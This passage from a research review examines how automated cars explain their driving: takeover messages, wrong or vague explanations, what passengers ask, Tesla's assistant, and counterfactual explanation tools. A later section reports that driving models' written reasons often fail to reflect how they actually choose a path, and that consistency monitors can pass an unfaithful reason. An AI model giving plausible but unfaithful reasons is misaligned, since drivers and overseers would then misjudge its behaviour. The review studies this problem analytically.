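| Version | 30 seconds before the roadworks | 15 seconds before | Average rank (1 = best) |
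|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | – | Beep | 3.61 |
| Reason | – | Beep, then spoken reason | 2.83 |
| Notice | Spoken warning that a request is coming | Beep | 1.87 |
| Notice and reason | Spoken warning with the reason | Beep | 1.70 |

Thirteen people ranked advance notice with a reason first, and nobody ranked the beep alone first. Adding a reason to either the notice or the beep made no significant difference to the ranking. Wiehr and colleagues conclude that drivers prefer advance notice and spoken explanations to the usual handover, but the preference seems to come almost entirely from the notice.

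The message with a reason may have been too long. In one scenario, it warned of an erratic red car ahead, listed the car's recent lane changes, said its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the participant to take over before the roadworks. In English, this message is 35 words long and takes about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. Played after the beep, it would fill nearly all the time available for the takeover. One participant knew from the beep what to do but then "forgot because the explanation distracted me". Even with advance notice, eight people complained that the version with a reason took too long or gave too much information.

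Fifteen seconds is also long compared with the urgent takeovers in a review of 25 studies that Wiehr and colleagues cite, where drivers had an average of about 6.4 seconds and took about 3 to react. Wiehr and colleagues compared rankings, interviews and questionnaires, not takeover times or steering, so their results cannot show which handover was safest. They found no significant differences in trust in the questionnaires. Because of the coronavirus pandemic, they tested fewer than half of the 48 people they had planned for, and each person experienced each version only once.

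One participant suggested giving more information only to drivers who want it. Taylor and colleagues tested this idea with an on-demand agent in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. Manhua Wang ran a simulator study with 39 people in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*. They preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to road hazards.

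The strongest results in favour of one-way explanations during takeovers come from *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset released in August with a summary of the findings. No paper seems to have followed yet. The researchers compared a basic display with an explanatory one that gave information before, during and after the handover. They tested 64 participants in a Level 3 simulator, with both planned and unplanned takeovers.

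The drivers did not take over significantly faster with explanations, but they drove more steadily. Variation in their steering angle fell by 58%, and variation in their sideways speed by 46%. Ratings of trust and perceived safety rose by more than 1.4 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the group with explanations would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 84% of the time.

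It makes sense that an explanation would improve the quality of a takeover more than its speed, because a driver can grab the wheel at the sound of a beep, but it helps to know where the hazard is before steering. The study may, however, have missed a modest gain or delay in takeover time. If half the participants used each display, it had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

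The effect on trust is suspiciously large compared with the effects that Avetisyan et al. and Jin et al. found. Using a car in a simulator may affect people more than watching a video. The explanatory display may also have differed from the basic one in other ways, such as a clearer layout or an earlier warning. Wiehr et al.'s rankings show how much an earlier warning alone can matter. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a display with the same layout and timing as the explanatory one but no reasons.

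### When the explanation is wrong

All these experiments used correct explanations. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the car drives well but explains its driving badly. In the study, 232 people in the United States, with an average age of 23.6, watched videos of a simulated car dealing with common causes of crashes and responded as if they were riding in it. Each person saw nine scenes three times, in random order, and only the explanation changed between viewings of the same scene.

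If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate message stated that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. The second version gave the right action but named a cyclist as the reason. The third version got both parts wrong, stating that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
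| Comfort with relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Every step down was significant. Confidence fell further when acting on the false description would have caused a crash. People rated the driving lower even when only the words had changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. This reaction is sensible if the words reflect what the car perceived. A car that brakes correctly for a pedestrian it has mistaken for a cyclist might misjudge how fast the next pedestrian will move. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the mistake is much weaker evidence about the driving. The participants couldn't tell which was the case, and they couldn't ask because the messages were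 one-way.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to real cars. People who watch a scene three times with different explanations are bound to notice the mistakes, particularly when they have nothing else to do. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which non-experts tended not to notice errors in explanations and believed the system anyway. A driver who looks up from a film and hears about a cyclist when the hazard is a pedestrian may search for the cyclist and overlook the pedestrian. People who notice an error may lose confidence in a car that is driving well, while those who miss it may act on a false belief. The study measured only the loss of confidence. It also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

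An automated car can avoid exposing its errors by giving vague explanations. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied this at the University of Oxford with 39 passengers in virtual reality. The passengers took three rides of about four minutes each in a Level 4 car that always obeyed the rules and avoided collisions. On one ride, the explanations used only general terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any mistakes in what the car had recognized. On the other two, the explanations were specific enough to reveal its mistakes. One of these rides had 1 wrong message out of 22, which called a car a van, and the other had 12 out of 24, including one that described a green traffic light as switched off.

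On a seven-point scale, passengers rated their safety at 4.9 both with vague messages and with specific ones that contained one mistake. Vague messages therefore had no advantage when mistakes were rare. When half the specific messages were wrong, the safety rating fell to 3.9, and anxiety rose from 2.8 to 3.9. Passengers also wanted to take control significantly more than they did with vague messages.

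Vague messages might be kinder to a passenger who can't intervene, if the car's mistakes are harmless, but they would hide information that a Level 2 driver needs to supervise the car. A car that misidentifies half of what it describes deserves close attention, even if it has not yet hit anything. The anxious passengers in Omeiza and colleagues' study had therefore drawn a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, while the calm passengers had less evidence to judge by.

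### Why more trust can be worse

Most of these studies treat a rise in trust as a success. But calibrated trust requires drivers to learn a system's shortcomings as well as its abilities, as Kraus (2019) argues in *The more you know*. A trust score can rise while safety gets worse. Suppose, for example, that a Level 2 car makes 100 manoeuvres, 5 of them dangerous mistakes, and that the driver can step in each time.

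| | Steps in when the car is wrong (out of 5) | Steps in when the car is right (out of 95) | Lets the car carry on (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| Soothing message | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| Informative message | 4 | 4 | 92 |

Both messages increase reliance on the car, and both would probably raise trust scores on a questionnaire. The informative message leads the driver to interfere less with good decisions while still catching four mistakes out of five. The driver misses four of the five with the soothing message, yet a designer who looked only at the last column would choose it.

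An experiment can tell the two apart only if the car is sometimes wrong and the experiment records what people do both when it is wrong and when it is right. None of the experiments above compared a car that drove well with one that drove badly. Kaufman and Omeiza and their colleagues varied the accuracy of the explanations but kept the driving good throughout. The summary of the 2026 dataset suggests that the explanatory display may have helped calibrate trust, but a higher average rating can't show that.

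### What a joint explanation has to beat

One-way messages with a few words about what the car has detected are enough to raise scores on questions about the scene. Participants in these studies did not have to predict what the car would do in a new situation, so it is unclear how much the messages improved their mental models. Understanding is therefore where a dialogue has the most room to improve on one-way messages, especially after a takeover or on a quiet road, when the driver has time to ask questions.

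A correct reason given before the car acts usually raises trust a little, and sometimes a lot. To be much of an advance, a dialogue would have to do more than raise trust further. It would have to help people trust the car less when it is wrong, which one-way messages have not yet been shown to do.

For takeovers, a jointly built explanation would have to outperform an early warning with little or no explanation, followed by a clear signal to take control. Giving reasons may help drivers steer more steadily, but there is no good evidence that it helps them take over faster, and a long explanation can distract them. Any dialogue would have to fit in before the signal and stop when it sounds.

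One-way messages fail most clearly when they don't match what the driver sees. If the car brakes and gives a cyclist as the reason, a driver who can see only a pedestrian has to guess whether the car misperceived the scene or just used the wrong word. The car receives no signal that the driver has noticed a mistake, and may make the same one at the next crossing.

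## What people ask about a car's decisions and how they explain driving

Knowing what drivers would say helps in designing a dialogue that lets them respond to the car. Researchers have let people question a car that seemed able to answer, recorded drivers' reasons for their own manoeuvres, and interviewed car owners about automated driving that puzzled them. Such studies can show what a dialogue would have to handle, but not whether handling it well would improve understanding, trust or takeovers.

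### Questions for a car that seemed to answer

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, ran a Wizard of Oz study with 17 licensed drivers. They told participants to imagine being passengers in a fully automated car that they could not take over. Each person watched six 30-second videos filmed through the windscreen. Two were uneventful, two showed a near-crash and two showed a crash. After each video, participants could type questions to the car for as long as they liked. A hidden researcher typed answers based on experts' notes about the scene, or "I don't know" if the notes didn't help.

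The participants asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five categories:

| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To know the car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" |
| To check a guess about what had happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| To contest a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
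| To regain trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | "Was there any damage to the vehicle?" |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "Can you normally see what the road signs say?" |

The shares would be different on an ordinary drive, because people had few questions, if any, about the uneventful videos. The footage also came from a US study of human driving, whose records include a driver who failed to notice a pedestrian and another who ran over a kerb after rummaging in the glove compartment. Participants were therefore asking about human lapses as if an automated car had made them, which probably gave them more to object to.

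Each main question led to three or four follow-ups on average, so at least three-quarters of all the questions were follow-ups. This looks like a strong argument against one-way explanations, because an engineer who anticipated every main question would still have missed most of what people asked.

One exchange seems to weaken the argument. A participant asked why the car had suddenly moved into the centre lane, and the hidden researcher replied that the car was trying to avoid being hit from behind. The participant then asked whether the vehicle behind had been too close, whether it had hit the car, and why the car had expected it to. When the participant next asked whether the car could have used the right lane, the researcher said another vehicle was approaching there. Finally, the participant asked whether the car had been going too slowly, and the researcher said no.

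A fuller first answer, such as "A vehicle was too close behind, and another was approaching in the right lane", would have covered four of the six questions. Molaei and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others arose only because the video showed only the view ahead; in a real car, the participant would have felt a collision. The remaining question, about going too slowly, concerns whether the car was at fault, and an engineer is unlikely to have put the answer to that in a message.

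### What only a dialogue can handle

A display or a single answer is enough for questions about the speed limit or what the car has detected. Questions about what the car can do are harder to answer because they may assume something false. Some participants asked whether the light was good enough for the car to see. A plain "yes" would be true, but would leave them thinking that the car depends on light as a person does. Molaei and colleagues recommend explaining how light affects each sensor. Scattered sunlight can disturb lidar, which measures distances with lasers, while radar works in any light. A question-and-answer system could give this explanation, but it would not check whether the person had understood it.

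Someone who contests a decision by asking why the car advanced when there was another vehicle in front is asking for a reason, but also stating a fact and suggesting that the car should have waited. If the car detected the other vehicle and judged the gap to be safe, the person needs an explanation, but if it missed the vehicle, the objection should be used to correct it. A question-and-answer system that treats every objection as a request for a reason will justify the decision even when the car missed the vehicle.

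Some participants went on to ask the car to slow down or pull over. The car must either comply with such a request or give a reason for refusing, so an explanation alone is not enough. This matters most to a Level 4 passenger, who may have no other way to influence the driving, whereas a Level 2 driver can brake without asking the car.

Participants also offered help, for example by asking whether they should call for assistance. A question-and-answer system cannot do much with such an offer, because it would need to ask the passenger for something. If the car is stuck in snow, for instance, a passenger can get out and look at the wheels. Participants even asked the car "Was anyone hurt?", which the people inside can often answer better. Because the hidden researcher could draw only on notes about the scene, the study does not show what a car could have done with the help people offered.

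Participants addressed the car as a single agent, although separate programs may detect objects, plan the route and control the brakes. Answering a simple "why" question may therefore require records from several of these programs.

A car should do more than wait for people to ask questions, because Molaei and colleagues noticed that participants often struggled to ask comprehensive questions about what they had seen. Their first study did not test whether the answers improved understanding, which was the purpose of their second.

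### How people explain driving

A "why" question about driving can have several correct answers. For example, a car might stay behind a lorry to let a motorcycle pass (the purpose) and because the motorcycle is approaching (the cause). A counterfactual explanation is that the car would have overtaken if the left lane had been clear.

Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of explanation in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They showed 54 people short overhead animations of traffic and asked them to explain a blue car's actions, with separate instructions for each kind of explanation. Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations. All participants were observers, not drivers or passengers, and the raters could not reply to the explanations they read.

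Raters slightly preferred explanations by purpose and by cause to counterfactual ones, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 for ratings on a five-point scale. The content of an explanation mattered more than the instruction its writer had received. Explanations that seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions got higher ratings, both for quality and for helping people judge when to trust the car. Mentioning goals was the best predictor of quality that the researchers tested, but the correlation was only about 0.31. The same people judged both content and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything.

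The researchers told half the explainers that the blue car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to how much raters thought the explanations referred to purpose, or to how highly they rated them. People seem to find it natural to talk about an automated car as if it had intentions. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that people may credit a car with human judgement if its messages say that it "wanted" to avoid a pedestrian, and that a manufacturer could use such wording after a crash to draw attention away from its own responsibility.

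A car can still discuss alternative actions, even though people rated counterfactual explanations poorly. The instruction for those explanations was to describe changes to the scene that would have made the car act differently, such as removing the pedestrians from a crossing. Someone who asks whether the car could have used the right lane is asking about a different action in the same scene. The instruction for explanations by purpose was to say why the car took these actions "over different actions". An answer such as "The right lane would have put us in the path of another vehicle" is therefore an explanation by purpose, the kind that people preferred.

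Ratings also measure only what people like. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations by purpose help anyone predict what a car will do. In earlier research they cite, counterfactual explanations made people better at predicting the decisions of simpler systems, such as one that judged whether someone was over the drink-drive limit. This could be true of driving too, since a driver who hears that the car would have overtaken a lorry if the lane had been clear also learns something about how it may behave behind the next one.

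Raters' preference for longer explanations also transfers badly to the road. The raters could read at leisure, but drivers are brief when they explain their own manoeuvres in traffic. For *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 experienced drivers, including five driving instructors, on a 14.5 km route through Brisbane. The participants drove manually with a researcher beside them. They explained some manoeuvres during the drive and others afterwards, while watching a replay. The dataset, released in August, covers 2,050 events.

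The median explanation during the drive was 13 words, which takes about five seconds to say. The median for explanations given afterwards was 19 words, but the two sets mostly cover different events, so the comparison is rough. By contrast, the spoken takeover message that distracted one of Wiehr and colleagues' participants was 35 words long.

The researchers labelled each explanation for the three parts of situation awareness, and even short explanations could contain all three. During the drive, 89% of explanations mentioned something the driver had noticed, 94% covered what it meant for the driving, and 69% included a prediction of what might happen next. In one example with all three, a driver slows down for a light turning amber because the car close behind might not stop in time. The figure for prediction is uncertain because one person labelled most of the data. In a sample that three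 people labelled, two of them found predictions in 72% and 60% of explanations, and the third in only 13%.

The researchers set aside 861 events, 42% of the total, for later because discussing them on the road was unsafe or impractical. This may be the most useful figure in the dataset for designing a dialogue with a supervising driver. A Level 2 driver would not be steering but would still have to watch the traffic, so a conversation about the car's decisions would often have to wait too. Drivers can forget events in the meantime, and a few events dropped out of the dataset partly for that reason.

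About 9% of the events were manoeuvres that the driver did not make, such as a lane change that had seemed likely. The driver stuck behind the lorry wants to know about this kind of omission. To explain it, a car would need to record the options it rejected as well as the one it chose.

The wording of explanations should be easy to imitate. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed explanations from an older dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive-X, and found that most followed a few patterns. A typical one names the car, its action and often a reason, as in "The car slows down to let the pedestrian cross." Explanations of planned lane changes and overtaking tended to contain more phrases, while those about avoiding a sudden hazard usually had a single clause. Vocabulary also depended on the scene. People mentioned lights and colours at signals, and used words such as "slowly" and "steady"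 when the car was following traffic.

The people who wrote these explanations watched videos of someone else's driving, so they had to infer the reasons for it. The drivers in the Brisbane study knew their own intentions, at least as far as people can report them. If a car imitated either group's wording, the reasons it gave could still be false.

### Theories that drivers make up for themselves

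Most drivers can't ask their car about its decisions, so they guess. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 Americans who had owned a partly automated car for at least six months. Twelve of them drove Teslas. The interviewees had developed detailed theories about what their cars could detect and how the cars made decisions.

One driver thought that too many moving people and vehicles overwhelmed the system and made it stop. Another drove across the empty plains of Montana and North Dakota and concluded that the system needed enough activity around it to keep working. A third had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes, and he thought the difference was due to size. Another believed that the car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones.

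These theories affected how people drove. One man, for example, did not use the system around crowds of tourists. This was probably wise whatever the system's real limits were, but a wrong theory can also lead someone to rely on the car where it is weak. Interviews can't show which theories were right. Most of the Tesla drivers described a beta version of the software that Tesla has since replaced, so some of the faults may be gone.

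People found phantom braking, when the car brakes suddenly for no visible reason, the hardest to explain. One driver wondered whether an optical illusion had made the front camera detect a hole in the road. Another suspected the shadows of overpasses. If the system had registered an obstacle, a correct one-way message such as "Obstacle ahead" might have settled the matter, because a driver looking at an empty road would have known that the car was wrong. But the driver would still have had no way to report that the obstacle was only a shadow.

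Only one of the 16 drivers described using a built-in way to report problems. Whenever his car mishandled the gravel road to his house, he pressed a button that sent a recording to the engineers. The car did not show him what it had sent. It handled the road better after a later update, but he could not tell whether his reports had contributed. Others had specific knowledge but nowhere to send it. A driver in California said she had to set the shortest following distance because other drivers kept cutting into any larger gap, while the manufacturer had blamed that setting for somebody else's crash. A correct explanation alone would not resolve this disagreement, because the driver and the manufacturer each know something relevant about the risk.

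Experience corrects some mistaken beliefs without any dialogue. In *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers’ First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025) report a study of 29 first-time users of Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system. Participants answered a questionnaire about the system before learning anything about it, again after a short instructional video, and again after driving with it on a German motorway. The video was a one-way explanation, and the participants served as fallback drivers in real traffic.

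Schwindt-Drews reports that, from the beginning, people understood the system's main functions well but had many misconceptions about its limits. Their beliefs became more accurate after the video and again after the drive. However, their mental models became less complete after the drive, particularly about limits they had not encountered. For example, a driver who has just used the system in a motorway queue has learned how it handles queues but may be forgetting what happens in heavy rain.

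The study had no comparison group, and answering the same questions three times may have helped people get them right. The questionnaire also measured self-reported knowledge, not responses to takeover requests. Still, the drop in completeness suggests that explanations could be useful outside difficult moments. A system that tracks which limits a driver has met could bring up the others on a quiet road. A fixed reminder might work almost as well, though it would repeat what some drivers already know.

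### What the assistant in a Tesla can answer

Many new cars already have a conversational voice assistant, but that doesn't necessarily mean drivers can ask it why the car braked. Tesla is a useful case because it offers both an assistant, Grok, and an automated driving system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system in customers' cars. It had 1.7 million paying customers in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

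Electrek reports that when Tesla added Grok in July 2025, the assistant could talk but not control anything in the car. By February 2026 it could also set and change destinations, according to the Tesla release note reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6* (2026). By that summer, Grok could make calls, play music, adjust the climate control and answer questions about the car.

Those answers seem to be about the product rather than its latest decision. Autozine's *Tesla introduceert Grok in de auto* explains that Grok can consult the owner's manual, give advice on using and maintaining the car, and interpret dashboard warnings. Of the functions these descriptions mention, interpreting warnings is the closest to explaining the driving. It could help a driver understand a general limit, such as why the system may be unavailable in fog, but the manual cannot contain the reason the car braked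 a moment ago.

There is also no sign that Grok has access to that reason. In June 2026, Clubic's *Grok s'apprête à prendre davantage de place dans les Tesla* reported that Grok handled navigation while FSD ran on its own algorithms. If Tesla has kept them separate, any explanation Grok gave for a particular manoeuvre would be a guess.

Tesla plans to connect Grok to FSD so that drivers can give the car commands. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in June that drivers would be able to direct FSD by voice in about three months. In July, the company's head of AI confirmed that it was working on this, in reply to an owner who wanted to tell the car which lane or driveway to take, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026). Passengers in Tesla's robotaxis have another version of Grok. Infobae's *Tesla activó un asistente de IA que hace compras y envía mensajes* (2026) reported in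 October that it could add things to an Amazon basket, send emails and order coffee during the ride. The tasks in that report do not include explaining a sudden stop.

Grok is not a good way to report a fault either, if the February release note still applies. According to the note, conversations are anonymous to Tesla and "not associated with your vehicle". This protects the driver's privacy, but a complaint to Grok about phantom braking probably doesn't reach the engineers.

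Reality View, a display in version 15 of Tesla's FSD, is more closely connected to the driving system than the assistant is. Tesla began releasing this version in November 2026. The display generates a realistic picture of the car and its surroundings from above and shows what FSD plans to do. Teslarati reports that the model that steers the car also produces this picture. After phantom braking, a driver could check whether the picture contained an obstacle that wasn't on the road. But the explanation is still one-way, and it shows the car's plan without necessarily showing the reason for it. For example, it can show that the car plans to stay behind the lorry without showing that a motorcycle is the cause. Tesla also plans to let drivers point to a spot on the screen and send the car there, which again lets them give an order without learning why the car had planned something else.

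Other manufacturers may have gone further than Tesla. Electrek notes that most premium carmakers have put language models in their cars, and that in China even cheaper cars have them. Tesla's example therefore doesn't show whether any production car can explain its driving.

Drivers can already teach FSD not to slow down for a particular speed camera, though without a conversation. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe a function that slows the car down for speed cameras. Pressing the accelerator cancels the slowdown, and after two cancellations at the same camera the car no longer slows down there. The driver might know that the camera is out of use, or might just be in a hurry. The car does not prompt the driver for a reason, so it changes its behaviour in either case.

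## How an in-car explanation dialogue is designed

When a driver asks why the car is staying behind the lorry, the system has to identify what caused the decision, estimate what the driver already knows, choose when to answer, and handle the driver's reply. Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain*, a design essay, divides this work between an explanation engine, which searches for causes and keeps a model of the passenger, and a dialogue engine, which handles the wording. Researchers have built and tested most of these parts, but usually one at a time and without drivers.

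### Replaying the scene to find the cause

One way to find the cause of a decision is counterfactual simulation. The system rewinds a simulation of the scene to just before the decision, changes something, and lets the car's planning software decide again. Other road users are unpredictable, so it has to replay each version many times. These results are invented:

| Change to the scene | Replays in which the car stays behind the lorry (out of 100) |
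|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Remove the motorcycle | 12 |
| Replace the lorry with a van | 95 |
| Remove the car behind | 94 |

Removing the motorcycle lowers the count by 84, while the other changes make almost no difference. The motorcycle is therefore the reason to give the driver.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a program that works on this principle. CEMA simulates 100 versions of what might have followed, varying the other vehicles' destinations and movements at random rather than changing one thing at a time. It then looks for traffic features that correlate with the car's action. Suppose the motorcycle keeps approaching in 60 versions and drops back in the other 40. If the car stays behind the lorry in 57 of the 60 but only 8 of the 40, an approaching motorcycle raises the frequency of that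 action from 20% to 95%. CEMA fits a simple statistical model to all the features at once and ranks them by their weight.

To find the purpose of an action, CEMA compares results such as journey time and collisions between versions of the scene with and without that action. This works only if some versions show what the car avoided. If the planner overtakes only when the lane is clear, no version contains a near miss, and staying behind the lorry appears only to have delayed the car.

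CEMA explains a car's decisions by answering questions. In one sample conversation, a passenger asks why the car will change lanes, and CEMA answers that this will shorten the journey. In response to two follow-up questions, it adds that the vehicle ahead is about to slow down and turn right. The researchers translated each question by hand into a form the program could use, so they did not test whether it could understand speech.

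In four simulated scenarios, the causes CEMA found agreed with experts' explanations. In one scenario, it still found the main causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from. The researchers also asked 200 people to rate explanations of animated traffic videos. These viewers, who were neither drivers nor passengers, rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as good ones written by other people. Trust in automated vehicles was slightly higher among those who had already seen the explanations, but they had all seen a mixture of CEMA's and human-written ones.

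Replaying has an advantage when the car is wrong, because the simulation can start from what the car detected, even if it wasn't there. If the system mistook a shadow for an obstacle, removing that obstacle from the record would stop the car from braking in the replay. The driver would then learn that the detected obstacle caused the phantom braking.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a later program in which a language model queries a simulator to develop an explanation. With its four kinds of query, the model can add a vehicle, remove one, change what a vehicle does at a given moment to see what would happen, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each result, it drafts an explanation, then sends another query or stops. It can run up to ten rounds and averaged about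 five. The query that changes a vehicle's action suits a driver who asks whether the car could have used another lane, since the simulator can try it.

The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, comparing each model's explanations with those it wrote without the simulator. Another language model graded the explanations for correctness from 1 to 5, and the average grade was 0.23 to 0.64 points higher with the simulator. The real benefit in a car is probably smaller, because the grades for AXIS came from its best-scoring round, which a car would have no grader to identify, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt.

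The grading model also predicted what the vehicles would do. With AXIS's explanations, it predicted a vehicle's goal more accurately for four of the five models, but it predicted the next action more accurately for only two and less accurately for three. These differences are uncertain because each model answered only 22 questions, and nobody has yet shown that AXIS helps a person make such predictions.

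### When a language model supplies the reason

It is much easier to give a language model a record of the driving and ask it for an explanation. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *What's Happening*, built a system in which GPT-4 receives data on the car's speed, braking, direction and surroundings, and answers passengers' questions. They report that it raised passengers' trust by more than 8% on average. But GPT-4 did not make the driving decisions, so it could only infer the reasons for them from the data.

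Some newer driving models produce both the text and the driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites the examples of LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, and Alpamayo, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Alpamayo takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence linking a driving decision to its causes, and then plans a path. NVIDIA advertises that such text can "explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions".

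Its 2026 successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, can also answer questions about the scene. NVIDIA offers this 34-billion-parameter model mainly as a tool for developers, for example to train smaller models. A model that explains its decisions to a driver must also work within the car's computing and response-time limits, which NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) discusses.

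Even when one model both plans the path and writes the explanation, the path may not be based on the explanation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of Alpamayo that plans the path has access to everything the language part has processed, including the images and recent motion. It can therefore plan without relying on the explanation. Suppose the model writes that it is staying behind the lorry because of a motorcycle, but the path continues straight on mainly because the car was already going straight. The motorcycle is there, but it isn't the main reason the car stayed behind the lorry, so the car might pull out in front of a motorcycle next time.

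Researchers call a stated reason "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its decision. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning hardly affected planning, but leaving out information about the route and the car's own motion made it much worse. They suggest the reasoning is a by-product. But they compared models trained differently, so the results don't show whether a particular model uses what it writes.

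Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether editing the text inside four existing models changes the path the car takes. They changed the text's meaning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and checked whether the path changed more than it did after a rewording with the same meaning. They compared these changes with the change caused by blanking out the cameras. The effect was largest in Alpamayo-1.5, where rewriting the decision moved the path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA and ORION, the path changed more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler than when they changed its meaning.

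Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 metres, more than half a lane if the shift were sideways. A safe car should also rely on its cameras when they contradict a false sentence. A small effect could therefore mean that the camera input outweighed the edited text, even if the model's own reasoning normally affects its driving.

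They also compared the models' unedited sentences with the accompanying paths. In the 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side only 71 times, no better than chance. Bends in the road may account for some of the mismatches, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. AutoVLA's path matched the direction in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Its text can therefore be a good guide to what the car is about to do without being the reason the car does it.

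Manalu and colleagues also adapted the replay method to models that drive from camera images. They erased the object that a model had named as important and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre that the text described. After the event, a car could use the same method to test whether it stayed behind the lorry because of the motorcycle. It could erase the motorcycle from the recorded images and check whether the new plan is to overtake.

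Training can make the text and the path agree more often. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a second model to check whether the description fits the scene, the reason fits the description, and the path fits both the reason and the stated manoeuvre. When they rewarded a driving model for passing these checks, 61% of its outputs on German roads were fully consistent, compared with 43% when they rewarded it only for path accuracy. Rewarding consistency also increased the path error by about 4%.

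The improvement was small in unusual emergencies. Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to images of 66 scenes. Their model recognized the hazard and responded appropriately because of it in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation was that it would yield to a cyclist, but its plan was to steer without slowing down. Foutter and colleagues note that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model can write a reason that fits the path without having used that reason to choose it.

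The same limit applies to checks during the drive. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum propose monitors that compare the planned path with the stated manoeuvre, and *Do What You Say* (2025) takes a similar approach with robots. Such a monitor could stop a car from announcing that it will yield when it does not plan to slow down. But it would allow "Staying behind the lorry because of the motorcycle" even if the motorcycle was not the reason, because the planned path still matches the manoeuvre. When a system cannot confirm the reason, it could say "Staying behind the lorry. There's a motorcycle on the left." This still warns the driver without claiming that the motorcycle caused the decision.

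### Estimating what the driver already knows

Once the system has a reason for the car's action, it has to determine whether the driver needs to hear it. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the driver's gaze. When the car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant if the driver has already looked at the pedestrian, but may be vital if the driver has not seen them. Gaze gives little help when the driver has looked straight at something without understanding it, such as a mattress on a motorway, or has understood the scene but expected the car to do something else.

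The proposed design has no measured error rate, but an invented example illustrates how gaze can mislead. Suppose 60 out of 100 drivers have noticed the motorcycle. The gaze tracker registers a glance at the left mirror from 54 of them, and from 16 of the other 40, who looked too early or didn't take in what they saw. If the system stayed silent after every glance, 16 of these 70 drivers, or 23%, would remain unaware of the motorcycle.

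Asking a question gives better evidence. If the system asks the 70 drivers what is coming up on the left, perhaps 51 of the 54 who know will answer correctly, and 2 of the other 16 will guess correctly. Only 4% of the drivers who answer correctly would be unaware of the motorcycle. "Have you seen the motorcycle?" is a worse question because it gives away the answer and makes it easy to say "yes" out of politeness.

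Asking drivers about the traffic also changes the awareness that the system is trying to measure, as Feng (2026) notes in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of research on drivers who may have to take over. Some drivers will look in the mirror only because they were asked, and then answer correctly. They now know about the motorcycle, which is useful, but the system should not conclude that they were watching the traffic before.

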